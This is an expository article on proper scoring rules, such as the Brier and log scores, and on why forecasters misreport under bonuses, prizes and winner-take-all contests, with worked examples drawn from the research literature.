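# Strategic misreporting under proper scoring rules in forecasting contests and AI training

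## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what conditions

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets her best average score by stating the probability she believes. Meteorologists adopted the idea in the mid-twentieth century to grade rain forecasts. Forecasting tournaments now use these rules to rank entrants, experimental economists use them to learn what subjects believe, and statisticians and engineers use them to fit models, including AI systems that produce forecasts.

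Strategic misreporting means that a forecaster states a probability other than the one she believes because she expects a greater reward for it. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive if her score is turned into a reward of the right form and nothing else she values depends on the forecast. These conditions often fail in practice.

### The two common scores

In the simplest case, a forecaster states a probability r for an event that will either happen or not. Let p be the probability she believes, so her report is honest when r = p, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a numerical score to each pair of r and x. It is proper if, for every p, reporting r = p gives the best expected score, with the expectation calculated using p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

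The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability r and the outcome x, (r − x)², and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln r if the event occurs, ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better and the maximum is 0, but there is no lower bound, so a forecaster who states 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Some people consider this a defect, though MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome also has nothing left to bet.

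The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. A forecaster who believes p and states r expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

If a forecaster believes p but states r, her expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². She cannot change the first term, so misreporting adds exactly (r − p)², which is zero only when r = p. Under the log score, misreporting adds p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also zero at r = p and positive everywhere else.

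Many sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose a sponsor pays the forecaster the probability she gave to what happened, which is r if the event occurs and 1 − r if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects 0.58 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from claiming certainty, so she claims certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this "linear score" also fails for continuous quantities. Their example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which gives a point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. Honest reporting always maximizes her expected score under this rule, but if she believes 70%, reporting 51% or 99% does equally well, so she has no reason to prefer the true figure.

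### Where the idea came from

Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that, under the verification schemes of the day, a forecaster often found it easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect his score than to analyse the weather. Brier thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a scheme that never influences forecasters in an undesirable way, but forecasts stated as probabilities seemed to him one case where it could be done. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the one-sided score defined above. In his worked example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. On the one-sided scale, a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and one who said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.22. The difference, 0.01, is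 the square of the 0.1 gap between the worse forecast and the observed frequency.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score to I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, Leonard Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterization in the 2007 published version of their paper.

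For yes/no events, any curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout gives a strictly proper rule. The rule uses the tangent to the curve at the forecaster's stated probability, r. Her score is the height of that tangent at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. If she believes the probability is p, her expected score is the tangent's height at p. The curve lies above each tangent except at the single point where they touch, so she does best by stating p, which selects the tangent that touches the curve at p. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules and, technicalities aside, all of them come from such curves. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, comes from the curve −p(1 − p), and the gap between curve and tangent at p is again (r − p)².

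### What a misreport costs

Take a forecaster who believes 0.7.

| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 | −0.611 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.2125 | −0.617 |
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.2500 | −0.765 |
| 1.00 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.3000 | −∞ |

If she believes the probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04 and stating certainty worsens it by 0.09, the squares of 0.2 and 0.3. The penalty for claiming certainty is far larger under the log score. Yet a report of 0.9 beats the honest one whenever the event happens, which she expects seven times in ten. The honest report is better only on average, because over ten such forecasts she would expect the report of 0.9 to gain her 0.08 seven times and lose her 0.32 three times.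 A forecaster who cares about something other than her average score may therefore prefer to misreport.

Small misreports barely worsen the expected score. A forecaster who believes 0.70 but reports 0.75 worsens it by about 1% under either the Brier or the log score. MacKay explains that smooth proper scores in general behave this way because the expected score is flat at its optimum, so the loss from a small misreport grows with the square of its size. The multiplier on that square depends on the rule. It is the same at every probability for the Brier score, but for the log score it is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1. Reporting 49% instead of a believed 50%, or 1% instead of a believed 2%, worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001. Under the log score, the expected loss from the second misreport is about twenty times that from the first.

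This flatness makes the guarantee fragile. Suppose exaggeration earns the forecaster an outside benefit at a constant rate k, measured in units of Brier score. Overstating her probability by d then gains her kd and loses her d² in expected score, so her best exaggeration is d = k/2. If k is 0.1, she overstates by five percentage points, gaining 0.005 and losing 0.0025. For any positive k, honesty is no longer optimal unless her probability is already 100%, because a small enough exaggeration gains more than it loses. A sponsor can shrink the distortion by increasing the reward for the score, but cannot remove it that way.

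### Four conditions for honest reports

Properness is a fact about a formula. To get from there to honest reports, four things must hold:

1. The forecaster's payoff rises in proportion to her score, apart from any added terms that her report cannot affect.
2. She is risk neutral, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she has. Failing that, she has no outside stake in the event and the payments are small.
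3. Neither her report nor anything else she does changes the outcome, and the report earns her nothing besides the score.
4. Which questions count, and with what weight, depends neither on what she reports nor on how the events turn out.

A fixed bonus for good scores can reward misreporting. Suppose an employer pays a set sum for any forecast with a Brier score below 0.05. If our forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she never collects. If she reports 0.9 instead, she expects to collect 70% of the time. MacKay concludes that a weather forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score and must not depend on passing a threshold. A prize for the top-ranked entrant also breaks this condition.

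According to *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change a forecaster's best report. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, extend this to added amounts that depend on other people's forecasts. A sponsor may therefore pay each forecaster her own score minus the average score of everyone else without changing her incentives. This payment is called a peer score, and it measures how she did relative to others on the same question. Witkowski and colleagues also note that dividing her score by the sum of everyone's scores does change her incentives, because that sum can differ between outcomes.

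*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who values money linearly reports honestly whether or not she has other stakes in the event. If she doesn't value money linearly, for example because she dislikes risk, she may misreport even if she has no other stakes, and her report approaches honesty only as the payments shrink towards zero.

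Suppose, for example, that a forecaster's satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth, and a sponsor pays her a fixed sum times one minus her Brier score. If she has no other money and believes an event is 70% likely, her best report is about 65%, because a report closer to 50% reduces the difference between what she is paid if the event happens and if it doesn't. If she already owns ten times the largest possible payment, her best report is 69.6%.

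In the closing section of his 1971 paper, quoted at length in Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, Savage observed that large payments make an expert think harder but also make her answers reflect her feelings about money. He hoped that small or even purely symbolic payments on top of an ordinary fee would help. Small payments address risk aversion, but as the previous section showed, a weak incentive for accuracy leaves more room for outside benefits to influence her answers, so no single size of payment suits both problems.

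Outside benefits can include reputation as well as cash. Savage worried about the professional expert's wish "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy" of retention and promotion, and he thought this complicated every use of proper scoring rules with such people. A consultant who expects confidence to impress her client, for example, has a reason to report more confidence than she has. The proof above also assumes that the forecaster cannot affect p. This assumption fails for a manager who forecasts that her own project will finish late and is able to delay it, because she can bring about the outcome that gives her the best score.

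The easiest condition to overlook concerns which questions are scored. Savage gave the example of a geologist who advises an oil company on where to drill. The company can score his forecasts if it drills regardless of what he says, but if it drills only where he is optimistic, it never tests his pessimistic forecasts and cannot carry out the scoring contract as written. Savage found the same problem in medicine and business, where nobody learns what would have happened if the surgeon had operated or the firm had launched the product. A forecaster who can choose her own questions has a simpler way to improve her average score, which is to choose easy ones.

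Weights that vary with the outcome distort reports even when every question counts. Meteorologists often use a skill score, which expresses a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. For example, the reference might be the historical frequency of rain, 0.2. On a single day, this reference has a Brier score of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry, and the formula divides the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's. Her errors on a dry day therefore count sixteen times as much as her errors on a wet one. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she maximizes her expected skill score by reporting about 13%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this type are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although they cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the gain from misreporting shrinks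 as the number of independent forecasts grows. A single outcome has little effect on the divisor when it is averaged over many days.

### Misreporting without intent

Talking about motives is convenient here, but the mathematics holds without them. Some report maximizes the expected payoff, and any process that selects for the payoff will tend towards that report.

Statisticians rely on this fact when they fit models. Gneiting and Raftery describe a general method of choosing the parameter values that give a model the best mean score on past data under a strictly proper rule. As the data accumulate, the chosen values approach the true ones. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method in statistics, is the special case that uses the log score. The software finds the true frequencies without any intent to be honest, because those frequencies maximize the expected score under a proper rule.

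If we replace the mean score with the threshold bonus described earlier and run the same search on events that happen 70% of the time, the search will settle on a figure above 78%, because only those reports earn the bonus when the event happens. It will do this without any representation of what a lie is. The same thing can happen among people who all report exactly what they believe. If an agency employs a hundred forecasters, some of them overconfident by temperament, and promotes whoever earns the most bonuses on events like these, it will fill its senior posts with overconfident forecasters.

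## Why a prize for the best score changes the best report

A winner-take-all contest gives its whole prize to the entrant with the best score. An entrant who wants only the prize needs only to beat everyone else's score. This breaks the first condition for honest reports, that her payoff rise in proportion to her score. A contest with one yes/no question is enough to show the effect.

### Two forecasters and one event

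Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, here called Ann and Ben. Ann believes an event has probability 0.8, and Ben believes 0.9 and reports it. If Ann reports 0.8, Ben scores better if the event happens, so she wins only if it doesn't, which she expects with probability 0.2. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she expects with probability 0.8. Reporting 0.91 therefore quadruples her expected chance of the prize, while worsening her expected Brier score by only 0.0121, the square of the 0.11 gap between her report and her belief.

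| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score, by Ann's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, honest: 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.1600 |
| Ben: 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.1700 |
| Ann, exaggerating: 0.91 | 0.0081 | 0.8281 | 0.1721 |

If Ann reports honestly, she expects a better score than Ben's but also expects to lose to him four times in five. She would lose by 0.03 and win by 0.17, but the prize doesn't depend on the margin. If she states 0.91 instead, she expects a slightly worse score than Ben's but expects to beat him four times in five, by 0.0019 each time.

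*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes this as accepting a worse average score to get a higher variance. The standard deviation of Ann's score rises from 0.24 to 0.33. Replacing the Brier score with the log score would not help, because under any strictly proper rule for a yes/no event, whoever gave the higher probability to what happened gets the better score. The ranking on a single question is therefore the same under every such rule.

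Ann and Ben hold different beliefs, but an entrant can also gain by misreporting when everyone agrees. In the 2018 conference version of their paper, Witkowski and colleagues consider a contest in which every entrant believes an event has a probability of 0.9. If they all report 0.9, they tie and each has an equal chance of the prize, or 10% if there are ten entrants. If one reports 0.95 instead, her chance of winning rises to 90%, and her expected Brier score worsens by 0.0025.

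The prize may also go to the wrong person even when everyone is honest. The same version proves that a forecaster who states the exact true probability can have no chance of winning against just two rivals, one with a higher forecast and one with a lower. Frongillo (2022), in a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which three forecasters state 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% forecaster loses to the 90% forecaster if the event happens and to the 10% forecaster if it doesn't. If she moves to 0 or 100%, she expects to win half the time.

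### A prize on top of a score

Most people who compete on forecasts presumably care about both accuracy and rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled this mixture of motives in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. In their model, as Witkowski and colleagues describe it, two forecasters report on a single event. Each has seen noisy evidence, so neither can be sure what the other believes. Each is paid under a proper scoring rule and also values a bonus for outscoring the other, which may be a prize or just the satisfaction of winning. A parameter sets the weight on the bonus relative to the score.

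Lichtendahl and Winkler first consider a competitive forecaster whose rival reports honestly. They find that she should typically extremize, which means stating a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

Ann exaggerates more as she puts more weight on winning. We can show this in a case simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the event has a 50% chance before anyone sees evidence. After Ben sees his evidence, his belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He is calibrated, meaning that events he gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and he reports what he believes. Ann sees separate evidence, believes the event has probability p, and must choose her report r without seeing Ben's.

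Because Ben is calibrated, he tends to state high probabilities when the event is going to happen and low ones when it isn't. If it happens, the chance that his report falls below r works out at r². If it doesn't, the chance that his report falls above r is (1 − r)². Ann's chance of winning is therefore

p r² + (1 − p)(1 − r)².

Let w be the weight she puts on winning and 1 − w the weight she puts on her score, measured as one minus the Brier score. Her misreport costs her (1 − w)(r − p)² and changes her chance of the bonus, which is worth w times the expression above. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

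r − ½ = (p − ½) / (1 − 2w),

until r reaches 0 or 1 and can go no further. Ann takes the distance between her belief and 50% and stretches it by a factor that grows with w. If she believes 0.7, her best reports are as follows.

| Weight on winning (w) | Best report | Chance of winning | Added to expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 37% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 41% | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 49% | 0.018 |
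| 0.25 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.040 |
| 0.30 or more | 1.00 | 70% | 0.090 |

She claims certainty once w reaches 0.3, well before the bonus becomes her only concern. She has no direction in which to exaggerate only if her belief is exactly 50%, and even then honesty stops being her best policy once w exceeds one half. *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, LeCompte's short summary for investors of a working version of Lichtendahl and Winkler's paper, also reports that more competitive forecasters exaggerate more.

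At a weight of 0.25, Ann says 90% when she believes 70%. Anyone who checks her record will find that events she put at 90% happen 70% of the time, and will probably conclude that she is overconfident. Her judgement is fine, but her reports are exaggerated. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who takes competitive forecasts at face value will also look overconfident, while one who corrects for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. For Ann's reports, the correction is to halve their distance from 50%.

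The correction has two weaknesses. The decision maker has to know how much Ann cares about winning, which she has no reason to disclose. The correction also can't fully recover her beliefs, because at this weight she reports 100% whenever her belief is 75% or higher. If her beliefs are spread as evenly as Ben's, the best estimate of her belief when she reports 100% is 87.5%. That estimate is right on average, but the decision maker can't tell whether she believed 75% or nearly 100%.

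If Ben wants the bonus too, Ann can no longer assume that his reports match his beliefs. Lichtendahl and Winkler therefore also look for an equilibrium, a pair of reporting strategies in which neither forecaster can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium reports are still not honest when both forecasters compete for the bonus.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) gives an exact equilibrium for one event when two forecasters care only about winning the prize. One reports 0, and the other picks 0 or 1 at random. Suppose Ann believes the event is 30% likely and reports 0, while Ben believes it is 50% likely and picks at random. Half the time Ben also reports 0 and they tie. The other half he reports 1, and Ann wins if the event does not happen. Her chance of winning is 60%, and any report strictly between 0 and 1 would reduce it to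 50%. Ben expects a 50% chance of winning whatever he reports, so he has no reason to prefer an extreme report to an honest one.

According to the same paper, more entrants strengthen the incentive to extremize. Suppose Ann faces four rivals who each pick 0 or 1 at random. A report between 0 and 1 wins only if all four rivals are wrong, which happens one time in sixteen. A report of 0 gives her a better than one in four chance of winning, counting her share of ties.

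### Why no deterministic contest rule is strictly truthful

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can fix this. A deterministic rule always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes. Under their standard, strict incentive compatibility, a forecaster's honest report must give her a higher chance of winning than any other report, whatever she believes about the events and her rivals.

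The proof is a counting argument. Take one event and suppose everyone except Ann reports 50%. For each report Ann might make, the rule must give one of four results: she wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. So among any five reports, say 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, at least two must give the same result. If 70% and 90% do, then when Ann believes 70%, she is no more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting 90%.

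There are 16 possibilities with two events and 256 with three. The total is finite however many events there are, but Ann can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some of her reports must share a result.

The theorem shows that forecasters can tell some lies without hurting their chances of winning, but it doesn't show that any lie must improve those chances. A sponsor could, for example, give the prize to Ann whenever the outcome she called more likely happens and to Ben whenever it doesn't. Neither of them could gain by lying. But Ann would have no reason to report 70% rather than 99%, as with the zero-one score, and Ben would have no reason to forecast at all. Giving the prize to the best score is worse in that it can reward lying, as when Ann raised her chance of winning from 20% to 80% by exaggerating against Ben.

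The argument does not cover rules that use chance. A lottery can raise a forecaster's probability of winning by tiny amounts as her report improves, so every report leads to a different result.

### Guessing a number

The misreports so far have moved towards 0 or 1, but that depends on the kind of question. Witkowski and colleagues also consider three forecasters who must each give a single estimate of a quantity that they all know is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The closest estimate wins. The honest estimate of the mean is 0.5, and if all three report it, each has a one in three chance of winning.

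Suppose Ann says 0.49 instead. She is then closest whenever the quantity falls below 0.495, the midpoint between her estimate and theirs, so her chance of winning rises to 49.5%. The smaller her shift, the closer her chance gets to one half. A large shift does much worse. If she says 0, she wins only when the quantity falls below 0.25. Any estimate between one sixth and one half gives her a better chance than the honest one.

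Her rivals can do the same. If Ben moves to 0.51, he also wins 49.5% of the time, and the third forecaster, still honest at 0.5, wins only 1% of the time. She would do far better by moving just past either rival. No three estimates are stable. If all three differ, either outer forecaster gains by moving towards the middle one. If two coincide, the third forecaster gains by moving closer to them. If all three coincide, as they would if the forecasters honestly reported a shared belief, any of them gains by moving slightly away.

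These forecasters have no private information, so their estimates can differ only if some of them report a number that none of them believes. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2011) studies forecasters who do have private information. Many forecasters estimate a quantity, and the closest wins. Each has a private clue as well as information that everyone shares. An honest estimate weights the two by their precision. In equilibrium, when the clues are fairly weak, each forecaster gives her own clue more weight than an honest estimate would.

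The distortion can be large. Suppose the shared information is worth two direct observations and each private clue is worth half an observation. An honest forecaster would give her clue a weight of one fifth, but the equilibrium weight is three quarters. Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that an honest estimate has the best chance of being close to the truth, but because it relies on shared information, it is also likely to be close to everyone else's estimate. A forecaster who relies more on her own clue is near the truth less often, but has fewer rivals nearby when she is.

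When each private clue is worth more than one observation, the clues cluster too tightly for this to work, so each forecaster ignores the shared information altogether and adds random noise to her own clue. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, also found that forecasts in a winner-take-all equilibrium differ too much from one another.

A sponsor who only wants the average of the estimates may benefit from competition. In the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, each competitive forecaster is less accurate than an honest one, but the average of a large competitive crowd is more accurate than the average of a large honest one. Honest forecasters all include the same shared information in their reports, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Competition shifts weight back towards each forecaster's private information. Witkowski and colleagues reply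 that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports.

### The best report depends on the rivals

The direction of misreporting can change even on a yes/no question. Ann, from the earlier example, believes the probability is 0.8 and wants only the prize. If Ben states 0.9, she should state a higher number. If he states 0.6, her honest report wins whenever the event happens, which gives her an 80% chance of the prize, the best she can do.

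Now suppose Ann, who believes the event is 80% likely, has ten rivals. Nine of them have learned to extremize and report 100%, and the tenth reports 70%. If Ann also reports 100%, she splits the prize ten ways when the event happens, so her expected share is 8%. If she honestly reports 80%, she can't win, because the nine beat her if the event happens and the tenth beats her if it doesn't. Her best choice is any report below 70%, which wins her the whole prize if the event doesn't happen, for an expected share of 20%.

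## Contests with many questions: who exaggerates and who plays safe

Real contests usually ask dozens of questions, and many organisers assume that this prevents strategic misreporting. They expect luck to average out, so that the forecaster with the best expected score wins, and honest reports give the best expected score. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar, Hsu and Frongillo call this belief folklore. They quote as an example Aldous's statement in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

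Aldous was writing about expected scores, and he was right about them. At the end of the same article, he adds that contestants who care only about winning should not report truthfully. Earlier theory had not refuted the folklore. Witkowski and colleagues had noted that strategic forecasters may extremize on some questions no matter how many there are, but a few exaggerated forecasts among a hundred honest ones would do little harm.

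### The lead and its spread

Suppose one question remains in a long contest, and Ann knows that Ben has stated 70%. She trails him by 0.05 on total Brier score. If she also believes 70% and says so, they get the same score on the last question and she loses for certain. If she states 90%, she gains 0.08 on him when the event happens, so she has a 70% chance of winning.

Now suppose she leads by 0.05 and believes the event is 90% likely. If she reports 90% and the event doesn't happen, Ben gains 0.32 on her and she loses the contest. She thinks there is a 10% chance of this. If she copies Ben's 70%, she keeps her lead whatever happens.

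The same reasoning applies to a whole contest. Let Ann's lead be Ben's total Brier score minus hers, so that she wins if it ends above zero. On a question where she believes p and states r, and Ben states s, her lead changes by a random amount. If Ben's forecast tells her nothing new about the event, this amount has

mean (s − p)² − (r − p)² and standard deviation 2|r − s|√(p(1 − p)).

The mean contains the usual penalty for misreporting, (r − p)². The standard deviation depends on the distance between the two reports, so Ann takes no risk on a question if she matches Ben's report, and more risk the further she moves from it.

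Over many independent questions, Ann's total lead roughly follows a bell curve, and her chance of winning depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies above or below zero. She gains by narrowing the spread if she expects to finish ahead, and by widening it if she expects to finish behind, perhaps because Ben knows more than she does. Misreporting by d lowers the mean by only d² but changes the spread roughly in proportion to d, so the effect on the spread matters more when d is small. Honest reporting is therefore exactly optimal only when she expects to tie.

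Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, reach a similar conclusion for contests in general. A contestant should maximize the variability of her performance when she is in a weak position and minimize it when she is in a strong one. If her position is neither weak nor strong, an intermediate level of variability can be best. Low ability, a handicap or a poor result in earlier rounds can put her in a weak position.

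According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, contestants should prefer a riskier performance if fewer than half of them win a prize and a safer one if more than half do. This is because an average entrant's expected performance is below the winning threshold when only the top tenth win, and above it when all but the bottom tenth do.

### A forecaster far ahead

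Monroe and colleagues use this logic to construct a case in which the best forecaster misreports her beliefs, no matter how many questions there are. Each event is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. Ann knows which it is for every event. Her rivals don't, so they believe every event has a 50% chance.

On every question, Ann believes that one outcome has probability 0.9. Suppose her rivals honestly state 0.5, which gives them a Brier score of 0.25 each time. If the other outcome occurs on a fraction f of the questions, Ann averages 0.01 + 0.8f by reporting honestly, so she loses once f exceeds 30%. If she states 0.7 instead, she averages 0.09 + 0.4f and loses only once f exceeds 40%.

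| | Ann states 0.9 | Ann states 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Her expected Brier score | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Mean of her lead, per question | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of her lead, per question | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Events against her before she loses | over 30% | over 40% |
| Chance of losing with 12 questions | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Chance of losing with 32 questions | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

Stating 0.7 reduces Ann's expected lead by a quarter and halves its spread. Monroe and colleagues call this hedging, but economists also use that word for insurance against losses elsewhere, so "moderating" is clearer.

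If Ann moderates her report from an honest 0.9 to 0.7, she still wins every contest she would have won with 0.9. If fewer than 40% of events go against her, 0.7 beats her rivals. If more than 20% do, 0.7 scores better than 0.9, so it wins whenever 0.9 would have. At least one of these conditions always holds.

If Ann were certain that her rivals would state exactly 0.5, she could do better still by stating 0.51, which loses only when more than 49.5% of events go against her. Monroe and colleagues choose 0.7, the midpoint between her belief and the rivals', because it still works when the rivals stray a little from 0.5. They report that with 32 or more events, moving every forecast by 0.2 beats any set of reports within 0.04 of Ann's beliefs, provided that her rivals' reports are also within 0.04 of their own beliefs. They measure these distances as a root mean square over all events. So this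 contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest, even with more events.

The table also shows that with 32 questions, an honest Ann wins more than 99.9% of the time. Moderating her reports raises her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point and worsens her expected Brier score by almost half. If she cares even slightly about accuracy for its own sake, she will report honestly. The example refutes the folklore for a forecaster who wants only the prize, but the incentive to misreport in this example shrinks rapidly as questions are added.

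Ann's rivals have little hope of winning with honest reports, so it is also unclear what they would do. Monroe and colleagues find an exact equilibrium for two events and one rival, Ben, when the chances are closer to even. Suppose each event has a 40% or a 60% chance, and only Ann knows which. When both have a 40% chance, she states 50% for both three times in eight. The rest of the time she states 0% for one event, picked at random, and 50% for the other, so she never states 40%. Ben states 50% for both events three quarters of the time, and otherwise states 25% or 75% for each at random.

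Nobody has worked out the equilibrium of this example for more than two events. Monroe and colleagues searched numerically for a way the uninformed rivals could gain by extremizing when there are very many events. They found none and conjecture that none exists. This seems plausible, because exaggerating at random on m independent questions lowers Ben's expected total in proportion to m but adds spread only in proportion to the square root of m.

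### Two rivals of similar skill

Two forecasters who care only about the prize may still report almost what they believe. Suppose Ann has settled her forecasts on every question but one, and doesn't know how far ahead or behind she will be on the others. If her lead on those is uncertain enough and centred near zero, each extra hundredth of a point on the remaining question adds about the same amount to her chance of winning. Her payoff then rises roughly in proportion to her score, which is the first condition for honest reports.

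Monroe and colleagues use this to bound how far she will misreport. Let β be the increase in her chance of winning per point of score, and let ε be the largest error from treating that increase as constant. A misreport of size d lowers her chance of winning by βd², and the error can offset this by at most 2ε. She will therefore never misreport by more than √(2ε/β).

To apply this to every question at once, they need three main assumptions:

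- Ann is uncertain about Ben's reports as well as about the events.
- Whatever she reports, her final lead has a standard deviation of at least 4, where 1 is the largest possible gap on a single question.
- She thinks the contest is close, with a chance of winning between about 20% and 80%.

If Ben's view of Ann meets the same conditions, both of them report nearly honestly.

These conditions are hard to meet. If Ann and Ben typically differ by 20 percentage points on questions with even odds, each question contributes a standard deviation of 0.2, and they need 400 questions for the total to have a standard deviation of 4. The limit on misreporting also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions.

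Adding questions also makes it harder to keep the contest close. If one forecaster is slightly better, her expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions and soon exceeds its spread. With 400 questions and a standard deviation of 4, a difference of more than about 0.008 in expected Brier score per question gives her over an 80% chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that the number of events may have to be small enough for the best forecaster to have peers. But their conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so forecasters may be nearly honest in contests that don't meet them.

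### More than two good forecasters

When Ann faces ten equally skilled rivals, at least one of them will probably be lucky, so she is likely to finish behind the best of them. Monroe and colleagues point out that even a skilled forecaster therefore has the same reason to extremize as someone who is behind. They expect the distortion to grow quickly with the number of rivals, but they have not proved it.

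As a rough example, suppose a contest has 20 independent questions and Ann thinks each event has a 70% chance of happening. Her expected Brier score is 0.21 per question, but she thinks she will need an average below 0.14 to beat her best rival. If she reports honestly, she reaches that target only if at most 2 of the events fail to happen, a 3.5% chance. If she reports 80% throughout, she reaches it even if 3 fail to happen, and her chance rises to 10.7%. Her expected score worsens by only 0.01 per question.

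This overstates Ann's gain because it treats the score she has to beat as fixed. Her rivals forecast the same events, so when few events go against her, rivals who agree with her also do well.

Monroe and colleagues suggest that most real contests have several good forecasters and many weaker ones, rather than a single forecaster far ahead. If so, we should expect more extremizing than moderating, even among the top forecasters. Some winners have described extremizing their forecasts.

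The same four researchers later studied very large contests in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They assume that every contestant has the same beliefs and wants only to win. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a single event is 80% likely. In equilibrium, eight of them state 100% and two state 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of the prize, and anyone who switched sides would have a smaller chance. A forecaster who honestly stated 80% would have no chance. The average of the ten reports is still 80%.

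With several questions, each forecaster gives a probability of 0 or 1 on every question, effectively betting on one combination of outcomes. As the number of forecasters grows, the share who bet on each combination approaches that combination's probability. The argument is that if nobody has bet on some combination, anyone whose chance of winning is average or worse would do better by switching to it.

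This argument works only if the number of contestants exceeds one divided by the probability of the least likely combination. Ten independent questions with even odds have 1,024 equally likely combinations, so the contest needs more than 1,024 contestants. With 20 such questions, it needs more than a million. The theorem therefore applies only to short contests with many contestants, and does not show what happens in a typical tournament with 50 or 100 questions.

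### Forty questions about one election

The examples above treat the questions as independent, but many questions about politics or the economy depend on the same few events. Suppose a contest has 40 questions about what a government will do next year, after an election that parties A and B are equally likely to win. Each of the 40 events has a 90% chance if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities states 50% for every question.

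| Report on every question | Expected Brier score if A wins | Expected Brier score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

An entrant who states 0.9 for every event has a much worse expected score than an honest one. But if party A wins, she beats every honest entrant unless 12 or more of the 40 events fail to happen, which has about a 0.04% chance. She therefore has almost exactly a 50% chance of beating all the honest entrants, however many there are.

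If the 40 events were unrelated and each had even odds, the same reports would have the same expected score of 0.41, but she would have only a 0.3% chance of beating an honest entrant because her errors would largely cancel out. When one election decides most of the questions, the errors all go the same way. The spread of her score then grows in proportion to the number of questions, so adding more questions about the same election doesn't discourage the gamble.

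Better information may not help an honest entrant either. If Ann has good reason to think that party A has a 60% chance, she states 58% on each question and expects a score of about 0.244, the best in the field. But she will almost certainly lose if one rival states 90% on every question and another states 10%, just as a forecaster between two extreme rivals does on a single question.

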